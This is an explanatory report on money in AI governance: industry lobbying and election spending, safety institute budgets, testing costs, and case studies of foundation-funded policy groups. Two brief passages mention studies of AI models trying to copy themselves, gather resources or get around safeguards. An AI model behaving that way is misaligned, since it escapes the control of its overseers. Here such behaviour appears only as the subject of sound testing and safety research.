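Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together reported more than $60 million in federal lobbying for 2024. That total includes lobbying on issues such as taxes and privacy, and the companies do not have to disclose how much of it concerned AI. OpenAI and Anthropic lobby mainly about AI, so their figures are easier to interpret. OpenAI's spending rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $0.7 million to a little over $3 million.

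The specialised funders gave an estimated $100–200 million for AI governance in 2025, at least 15 times as much as the two laboratories spent on lobbying. But most of the grants paid for research, training and other work that does not count as lobbying, and some of that work was outside the US. The companies' lobbying reports also leave out advertising, gifts to think tanks and much of their policy research, all of which can reach ministers and senators too.

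The industry has the advantage in elections. Its largest committee for the 2026 midterms was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited money for political advertising if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours one national set of AI rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The committee said it had raised $125 million in 2025, apparently including pledges that donors had not yet paid. Early in 2026, Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own committees, mostly in state elections.

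Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the opposing effort. It includes Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic, and super PACs that support candidates from each party. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much more has come from individuals who worry about AI safety.

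These sums put the industry's side ahead by $190 million to $40 million, or nearly five to one. The true ratio could be quite different, because the larger sum dates from the start of the election year and the smaller one is a single company's gift. The largest known donor to the campaign for stricter rules is an AI company, so the contest is not simply between companies and philanthropists. Established foundations could not even out the spending, because the tax code bars them from election campaigns, but their donors could do so with their own money.

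### The sums side by side

| | Amount | Year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation |
| UK AISI | £66m | 2025 | Annual budget |
| US government, AI safety and governance | $35–90m | About fiscal 2026 | Estimate, without defence |
| **Philanthropic** | | | |
| Specialised funders, AI safety and governance | $570m | 2025 | Mostly commitments |
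| Specialised funders, governance only | $100–200m | 2025 | Estimate |
| Established foundations, governance only | $40–100m | A typical year | Estimate |
| Ford Foundation, all causes | $700m | 2027 | Expected grants |
| **Corporate** | | | |
| Capital spending by four companies | $720–740bn | 2026 | Company forecasts |
| Amazon and Google into Anthropic | $51bn | Up to November 2026 | Paid |
| Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank into OpenAI | $110bn | 2026 | Paid |
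| Anthropic to three cloud companies | $276bn | 2026 to 2036 | Contractual minimum |
| Anthropic's revenue | $17bn | Third quarter of 2026 | Company results |
| Federal lobbying by four companies | Over $60m | 2024 | Reported spending, all subjects |
| Leading the Future | $125m | 2025 | Raised, apparently including promises |
| Meta's election committees | $65m | 2026 | Planned spending |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $40m | 2026 | Gift |

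The amounts are so far apart that it helps to convert one into time. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion. From July to September there are 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so in millions of dollars the company took in

17,000 ÷ 2,208 = 7.7 an hour

and needed

10 ÷ 7.7 = 1.3 hours

to take in CAISSI's $10 million for the whole year. That is about 78 minutes. Revenue is not profit, of course. In the second quarter, the only profitable one for which Anthropic had published full results when it filed, computing and infrastructure took 48% of revenue.

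CAISSI's budget is also small beside a foundation's. Ford expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027, and 5% of that would be

0.05 × 700 = 35

or $35 million, three and a half times CAISSI's appropriation. Ford could probably not give this money to CAISSI directly, but it could pay independent groups to do similar work. The first calculation makes outside scrutiny of AI look hopelessly underfunded, while the second makes it look cheap enough for one foundation to have a large effect.

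### Why parity is the wrong target

Building an advanced model requires data centres full of expensive chips. Testing the finished model takes far fewer chips, and writing a law to regulate it takes hardly any. A government or foundation can therefore oversee the industry without matching its spending, just as a crash-test laboratory can test cars without a car maker's budget.

Funders have long understood that they can't match what companies spend on AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, said that philanthropy "can't play on the capital expenditure turf". He wanted it to pay for the equivalent of seat belts and catalytic converters, such as tools that detect faked videos and systems for auditing models. The same article describes EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory with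 a budget of under $3 million a year, which stopped trying to build the largest open models because others have far more money to do so. It now studies how AI systems reach decisions and maintains software and data for other researchers, including some in government.

The cost of oversight still rises with the industry's spending, though probably much more slowly. One reason is that both sides hire from the same small group of experts. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, said that companies had hired away her staff for three or four times their pay. CAISSI's budget covers about 40 people at $250,000 each, but it would cover only ten if the centre had to spend $1 million on each to compete with a laboratory. Companies also keep releasing models and finding new uses for them, which gives testers more to do.

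Relative spending matters most when two sides are trying to persuade the same people. A study of how to test models is just as accurate if a company spends a thousand times more on data centres, but an advertisement in a close election can lose much of its effect if opponents run five of their own. On this reasoning, election spending is a better guide to who will win a political argument than the much larger spending on data centres.

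### Regulators in other industries

Regulators' budgets in older industries are a better comparison for these sums than corporate investment. The figures below are approximate and date from about 2024. Nuclear power revenue is estimated from assumed sales by American plants of 780 million megawatt-hours at $40 each.

| Industry | US regulator | Budget | Industry revenue in the US | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
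| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration, safety office | $1.7bn | $250bn (airlines) | 0.7% |
| Medicines | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), human drugs programme | $2.3bn | $490bn (after discounts) | 0.5% |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $0.94bn | $31bn | 3% |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. CAISI's $10 million is 0.015% of that. If the US spent the same share of industry revenue on overseeing AI as it does on overseeing aviation or medicines, the budget would be $335–470 million based on Anthropic's sales alone. At the share for the nuclear industry, it would be about $2 billion. Including the revenue of OpenAI, Google and other developers would raise these figures.

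This comparison probably overstates what CAISSI needs now. The aviation and medicines regulators approve products before sale and inspect factories, and the nuclear regulator licenses every power plant. CAISSI does none of this, so it would need a budget like theirs only if Congress gave it similar duties. Revenue is also an unstable guide in an industry that grows this fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, and 0.5% of that is $23 million. The same share of its third-quarter rate is $336 million. Few agencies could spend almost 15 times as much a year later without wasting a lot of it, and there is no reason to think the number of dangers to test for has grown as quickly as sales.

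These objections can't explain the whole gap. If overseeing AI needed only a tenth of the share of revenue spent on overseeing medicines, the amount for Anthropic would still be about $34 million, more than three times CAISSI's appropriation.

The older regulators also receive industry fees, which AI oversight lacks. Drug companies' fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's human drugs programme, and nuclear operators and other licence holders pay nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. A fee of 0.1% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $17 million, more than CAISSI gets for the year. Critics of the FDA argue that fees have made it too eager to please the companies that fund it. But a legislature that can charge the industry does not have to choose between general taxation and philanthropy.

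### What independent testing costs

Another way to set a budget is to multiply the cost of testing a model by the number of models that need testing. Standard sets of questions are cheap to run. In 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis spent about $2,800 to run seven common tests on OpenAI's o1 model. Such tests can show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not whether a determined person could get past its safeguards and use it to make a weapon. Specialists have to spend weeks testing the model to find that out.

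The government centres give a rough range for the cost of this more thorough work. A CAISSI team of 24 testers would cost about $700,000 a model if it tested eight or nine models a year. UK AISI tested 30 models in about two years. Dividing twice its 2025 budget by 30 gives £4.4 million, or about $6 million, a model, but that overstates the cost of testing because the budget also covers a lot of research.

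Testing 50 models a year would therefore cost between $35 million and $300 million. Ford would provide the lower sum by giving 5% of its grants. The higher sum is about 0.04% of the four companies' capital spending, but more than the established foundations together are likely to spend on AI governance this year. Either sum would pay for testers and computing, but wouldn't guarantee that companies let the testers examine a model before release.

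## What has foundation-funded policy work achieved?

Since 2019, foundation-funded groups have supplied people and ideas for several major decisions on AI, including US limits on chip exports, the 2023 executive order on AI and California's AI safety law. It is not clear what would have happened in any of these cases without the grants. President Trump revoked the executive order less than 15 months after President Biden signed it, and California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter version of the safety law.

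### Why credit is hard to assign

An AI law or order usually has many causes. Biden's order followed the release of ChatGPT, public warnings from leading scientists, lobbying by companies and months of work by officials. A think tank that advised the White House can truthfully say it contributed, but so can dozens of other organisations. Results can also take years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019, and the chip controls that people most often link to its staff came in October 2022.

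Most accounts of success come from funders and grantees. In a review of its work in 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that its grantees had contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit and to the US executive order on AI. Contributing could mean anything from drafting a clause to attending a meeting.

Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety with environmentalism, where funders can measure water quality, wildlife and carbon emissions. They also point out that a grant to a researcher may change little if ten other teams are already pursuing the same idea, because one of them might have found the same result. Sometimes a group can't tell whether its work did good or harm. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind Lightcone Commons, closed one of its main programmes partly because the programme might have helped to speed up AI.

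Adding up groups' claims of credit can also overstate what they achieved together. Suppose a bill passes by a single vote, and five groups each won over one legislator who would otherwise have voted no. Each group can correctly say that the bill would have failed without its work. But a donor who funded all five and added up their claims would count the same law five times.

Good evidence would include a dated proposal, goals that the funder wrote down when it made the grant, and confirmation from officials with no stake in the money of what they had used. An evaluator would compare the outcome with, for example, that of a similar government that got no help, and would check a few years later whether the policy was still in force. Fellowships could produce even better evidence when more government offices want a fellow than a programme can supply, because the programme could choose among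 the offices by lottery and compare them afterwards.

There is very little independent evaluation of foundation-funded work on AI governance. Campos and Schiff's chapter is an academic study of the field, but it concentrates on history and strategy, and Campos founded an AI safety non-profit himself. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere checked how early grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund had done, but he looked mainly at small grants to individuals. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people who worked on long-term risks, or seemed likely to, what had drawn them to the field. Their answers help to show which programmes recruit people, but not whether any government then made better decisions. Officials who received advice from grantees would be better placed to judge that, but no survey seems to have asked them which grants helped.

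An outside evaluator would also have trouble with the records. Manifund noticed that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

### CSET and the chip controls

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, received the largest early investment in AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a first grant of $55 million over five years, then $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. Established foundations have given far less. Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $250,000 for work on the US government's use of generative AI, and Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $275,000 in general support. Together,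 these amounts are about 0.5% of Open Philanthropy's total.

Open Philanthropy said at the start that it wanted CSET to assess new technology, brief policymakers and train people for government posts. It worried that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that attention to AI could lead to premature and harmful regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant. Presumably it had decided that CSET could manage without him, and his move fit the goal of getting trained people into government.

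The best-documented link between foundation-funded work and policy is to the US export controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called them a "massive policy shift" after decades in which the market had mostly set US chip policy.

CSET researchers had published on this well beforehand. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Saif Khan described how the US and its allies benefited from China's dependence on foreign chips. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* cites an even earlier paper by Khan and Carrick Flynn on maintaining that dependence. Khan later handled semiconductor policy at the National Security Council and then advised the commerce secretary on AI, according to his biography at IFP, the think tank where he now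 works.

Other CSET staff were closer to the decision. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another White House official and a former CSET fellow, told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Several former officials said Chhabra's determination was central to the policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) also names Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny recruited from CSET and whom the news site Semafor called "one of the key architects" of the controls.

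This is stronger evidence than exists for most policy grants, because the proposals came first and their authors and colleagues then worked on the policy. It is still weak evidence of what would have happened without the grants. The first Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from many chips and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. Some controls would probably have come without CSET, perhaps later or with less attention to AI. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and the newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that was the case here, the grants mainly increased the number of well-prepared people in a position to act.

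The controls weakened after Biden left office. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that licence approvals had almost stopped, specialists had left the Commerce Department and trade talks had taken priority. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. One can also credit CSET with influence and still think the policy was a mistake. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

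### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Open Philanthropy lists ten grants between 2020 and February 2025 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group that began at Oxford University. The grants were worth $13 million in all, about an eighth of CSET's total. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it wanted GovAI to work out which policy goals would help, and to find and support capable people who cared about the issue.

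In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of the foundation-funded group GovAI and his colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and a way for governments to see what companies were building. Three months later, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government. GovAI can claim only part of the credit, because the paper's many co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the ideas were already circulating in the industry.

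The number of people trained is easier to count. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship that year, and that alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI. It is harder to say how many would have ended up there anyway, because people who apply already want to work in AI policy, and those who win a place are the most employable of them. GovAI could test this by following the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

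### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is a large research organisation that works mostly for the US government. After Matheny became its president in 2022, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend as he chose, and he put it into a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million that October. Its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* lists $2.5 million, and its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $6 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million, which brings the total for the five gifts to $27 million.

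Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements in it. Section 4, on safety, required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had provided the White House with "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on Section 4.

Senator Ted Cruz, a fierce critic of the order, built on that report in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But Cruz wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help in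 drafting it.

RAND probably helped write the safety section. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence of this than Cruz suggests, because the official gave them only six weeks before the signing, when the White House may already have settled on similar provisions. The $10.5 million gift arrived in the month of the signing, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The $5.5 million gift from April could have, but RAND has advised the government for decades and might well have helped without it.

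The order's main weakness was that a new president could overturn it. Two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, warned of this in April 2024 and recommended that Congress consider legislation. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Companies no longer had to report their safety tests, although the US AI Safety Institute survived and later became CAISI.

By May 2026 the Trump administration was returning to some of the oversight policies it had rejected, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks helped persuade the president the same month not to sign a new order. In June Trump signed one that set up a voluntary framework. RAND's drafts had been influential under a president who wanted them, but under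 Trump a few industry figures had more influence.

### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. It pays fellows to work in government or at a think tank, usually for a year or two. By late 2023, fellows were working in the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and congressional committees that handle technology.

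Assuming a fellow costs $150,000 a year, the $27 million that went to RAND would pay for 180 years of fellows' work. Fellows write memos and draft questions for hearings, but the official they work for decides what to use, so a better-informed office may still make the same decisions. Some offices would have found an expert without Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar fellowship for scientists since 1973, though it does not specialise in AI.

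The placements also have a political drawback. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Cruz was asking agencies about AI staff on loan from outside organisations, and his letter to RAND also named Horizon. An office that expects such questions may turn down a fellow it needs.

### METR and the companies' safety policies

METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. In early 2023, before GPT-4's release, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. METR became independent later that year. One of its largest gifts, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors to fund a few large projects. METR therefore depends less on Coefficient than most groups in the field.

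The most influential idea from foundation-funded policy work is the "if-then" safety policy. A company decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, and what it must do if a model has them. For example, if a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the company must protect the model against theft and misuse before releasing it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to write one.

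When Anthropic announced the policy, it thanked METR's team for their help. That is better evidence than a grantee's own report, because Anthropic had no grant to justify. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list METR among several developers of the idea, along with AI companies and the British government. They say Open Philanthropy funded "some but not all" of the policy work they list. Companies still set their own thresholds and can change them, so a published policy may not prevent a risky release.

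METR also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger cites METR's chart as part of the evidence that persuaded him AI progress was unlikely to slow down. He also notes that METR is struggling to keep the measure going, because new models can do most of its tasks. A grant for testing therefore has to cover new tests every year or two, or the results soon stop being useful.

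### Philanthropy's part in UK AISI

The British government has funded UK AISI from the start, and no foundation can claim to have created it. The government set up the original taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release, when ministers were hearing about AI every week from companies, scientists and the press.

Philanthropy helped the taskforce find expertise quickly. Its first partners, in September 2023, included METR's predecessor and the Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer.

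Training programmes provided some of the other staff. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The first group under that name had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time. Berger writes in his letter that MATS alumni make up "a meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He gives no figure for UK AISI, and he discloses that his wife works for MATS.

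AI companies also supplied senior people to UK AISI, including Leung and the research director, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. The institute also developed its own methods and has in turn influenced METR, which later adopted Inspect, the institute's testing software.

Without a decade of grants, Britain would probably still have set up some kind of AI institute, but the institute would have had fewer independent experts to hire and would have relied more on people from the companies it was testing. Even a small improvement could be worth a lot relative to the grants. For example, if people and methods funded by foundations made the institute's £66 million annual budget 5% more effective, the gain would be worth £3.3 million a year. Nobody has measured the real effect.

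Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that government centres still need outside expertise to do their basic work. It made five grants based on this argument in the first half of 2026. As a funder, it has a stake in the argument, but the small budgets of CAISI and the EU AI Office make the argument plausible.

### California's two safety bills

California provides the best test of whether funded groups can get a law passed, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, tried twice. Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode and the Center for AI Safety's action fund sponsored his first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In California, sponsors help to write a bill and organise support for it. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored his second bill, SB 53, in 2025, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

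Private foundations could not earmark money for lobbying on either bill, so donors' link to the bills is indirect. The Center for AI Safety had received Open Philanthropy grants for other work, and Encode had received money from the Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several California Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener based much of SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

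| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply to | Developers of models that cost over $100m to train | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500m |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
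| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1m per violation |

The companies and the governor together removed almost everything that would have forced a developer to act differently. The main duty that remained, to publish a safety plan and follow it, was close to what the largest companies had promised in Seoul. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. But SB 53 makes the promise harder to abandon, because the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan. METR's idea went from a non-profit's proposal to a legal duty in two years.

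The sponsors probably made a difference by keeping attention on the issue after the veto and giving Wiener a bill to work from. But the law also needed a governor willing to sign it and a Congress that didn't block it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which might have left SB 53 without effect. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

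Coefficient is cautious about claiming credit for AI laws. In his letter, Berger credits its housing grantees with leading the campaign for a California law, SB 79, but on AI he claims only that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field" and names no law. The industry's allies seem to take the groups' influence more seriously. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that describes some state AI policies as a cause taken up by non-profits tied to effective altruism. It also quotes a CNBC report on a $10 million campaign by Build American AI, a group connected to the super PAC Leading the Future, for a single national policy.

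### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant was $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, over three years from 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, a leading researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

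Whether the grant sped up AI depends partly on how much other money OpenAI had. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had received about $130.5 million in donations, of which Open Philanthropy's grant made up about 23%. The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015, but that figure was a pledge. The larger share weakens the defence that the grant hardly mattered, at least for the first two years. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times as much as the grant, and OpenAI no longer needed donors.

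The influence is harder to trace, because board meetings are private. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, became a director the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove him, lost their seats.

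## Would another dollar do more in AI governance than where it goes now?

The answer depends mostly on what the dollar does now and whether AI groups could have got it from someone else. A foundation that moves $50 million out of the best global health programmes gives up saving about 10,000 lives, and nobody can show that the same money would save as many through AI policy. The case for moving money is much better when a foundation's present grants do less good, or when its money would let a policy group depend less on Coefficient Giving and the AI companies. Money is no longer the main shortage in AI safety as a whole, and the field's largest funder says it lacks the staff to give money away faster.

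The argument for moving money rests on five claims:

1. AI could do very large harm.
2. Markets underpay for oversight of AI, because oversight is a public good.
3. The field gets little money for its importance.
4. Early rules are hard to change later.
5. Small grants can steer large public budgets.

Several of these claims also hold for the causes that would lose the money.

### How large are the harms?

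In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record on shorter-range questions) put it at 0.38%, about an eighth of that, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

They all answered before the release of ChatGPT, and some later evidence is worrying. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a later survey of specialists and superforecasters. They estimated that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times as high by 2028. Within months of the survey, leading models had reached some of that ability.

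A funder can accept the first claim without believing in extinction. An epidemic that kills ten million people would be bad enough, and a foundation such as Ford may care more about fraud, surveillance or lost jobs. But the size of a harm doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* reports that malaria, which is already a certain harm, kills around 600,000 people a year.

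### Who else would pay for oversight?

A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If a laboratory shows that a model helps beginners make a virus, and the developer fixes the model, everyone who might have caught the virus gains, but almost none of them will pay the laboratory. Companies do pay for some safety work. According to Manifund, for example, Nvidia has committed computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to research on the safety and security of AI agents. But companies have much less reason to pay outsiders to check their claims.

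In an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that guardrails for AI were a natural job for philanthropy because governments would not move as fast and companies should not necessarily regulate themselves.

This is a good argument for funding oversight, but a weak one for preferring it to global health. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Berger makes much the same argument about a malaria vaccine, since the people who need one don't vote in American elections and can't pay enough to interest drug companies.

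### Is the field still neglected?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. Giving to AI safety had grown from around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient.

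The comparison with climate is out of date. Manifund's list of funders implies about $1.6 billion for 2026, so climate giving, if unchanged, is now only six to nine times as large. If nothing else changed, an increase from $566 million to $1.6 billion would cut the value of an extra dollar by nearly two-thirds in one year, under the formula that Coefficient and similar funders use.

Models also became more capable, which probably raised the stakes, and Coefficient says AI progress has brought in more qualified researchers and made politicians more interested. Both make an extra dollar more useful.

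Most of the new money also seems to be for work other than policy. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track to commit over $1 billion this year to technical safety, security and field-building, about six times as much as in 2024. Some field-building trains people for policy jobs, but governance funding has probably grown more slowly than these figures suggest. A foundation that wants to work on a neglected problem should therefore look at governance before technical research.

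### Are early rules hard to change?

Around the end of 2023, MacArthur's Sears wrote that the next three to five years would be "defining" for AI governance. That period ends between late 2026 and late 2028.

Companies and officials are settling some of the rules now. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Three weeks later, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves. If Congress legislates later, it may well start from what companies already do, as California did when it turned voluntary safety plans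 into a legal duty. Work on the voluntary rules could therefore affect any later law.

But some early rules disappear quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and his chip controls weakened after he left office. Statutes and permanent agencies are harder to undo, so the argument from timing is strongest for grants that help create them and weaker for grants that pay for advice to one administration.

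A foundation can also estimate what it would gain by waiting. At a return of 6% a year, $50 million grows to about $56 million in two years, so waiting makes sense only if $56 million in 2028 would do more than $50 million today. Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more now, because organisations need time to hire and expand, and because many experts now expect AI to transform society within a few years. The case for spending now is weaker if such AI is decades away, since rules written for today's models may not fit the ones that turn out to be dangerous.

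### How much public money can a grant steer?

A grant's leverage is the amount of other people's spending, especially public spending, that it changes. In an essay on the AI arms race, MacArthur's president, Palfrey, gives two examples from climate policy: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which foundations and governments created together, and the Global Methane Hub, which came out of the 2021 UN climate summit and received hundreds of millions of dollars from American foundations.

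AI has smaller examples. Coefficient supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of tests that are now used to check models for cyber and biological dangers before release. It also funded Redwood Research's early work on staying safe when a model tries to get around its safeguards, and UK AISI now does such research too.

Suppose a foundation pays $5 million for research on what CAISSI needs, and the findings raise by 10 percentage points the chance that Congress gives the centre an extra $90 million a year for five years. In millions of dollars, the expected gain in public money is

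0.1 × 90 × 5 = 45

or nine times the grant. Whether this is a good deal depends on what the government would have done with the money instead, since taxpayers' money has other uses too.

Health funders can also find leverage. In the discussion with Reich, Berger put the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid at roughly $40 billion a year. Restoring 1% of that would bring back $400 million a year, 40 times CAISSI's budget. Leverage is therefore a reason to fund policy work in general. A health foundation may already know which officials to talk to about aid.

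### What would health programmes lose?

The aid cuts are the best reason to leave health money where it is. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the foundation projected child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time this century. Disruption to the US programme against AIDS also set back prevention and treatment in dozens of countries. When a government stops funding a cheap programme that works, a private donor can take over and save lives at the same low cost, so a health dollar can do more than it did before the cuts. GiveWell wrote in December 2025 that needs had grown over the year and would probably keep growing.

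However, private health money is growing too. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and may reach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called this "a one-off surge", but Coefficient's commitments for 2027 and 2028 are even larger. By September, Coefficient was asking in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) whether there would be enough fundable health plans and enough leaders to carry them out.

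These commitments make it only slightly easier for another health funder to leave, because an extra $1 billion a year replaces a fortieth of the $40 billion in cuts.

### Would an established foundation choose well?

A policy grant can do real damage, unlike a malaria net, which rarely makes anyone worse off. The grant might help pass a rule that protects large companies from competitors, or provoke a backlash that blocks a better law. Critics still argue over whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which was meant to make the race to develop AI safer, sped it up.

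Funders new to AI governance are more likely to make bad grants, partly because of the proposals they receive. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, where a proposal may still need money because other funders had good reasons to turn it down. An experienced funder can find out those reasons, but a health foundation in its first year of AI grants might not know whom to ask.

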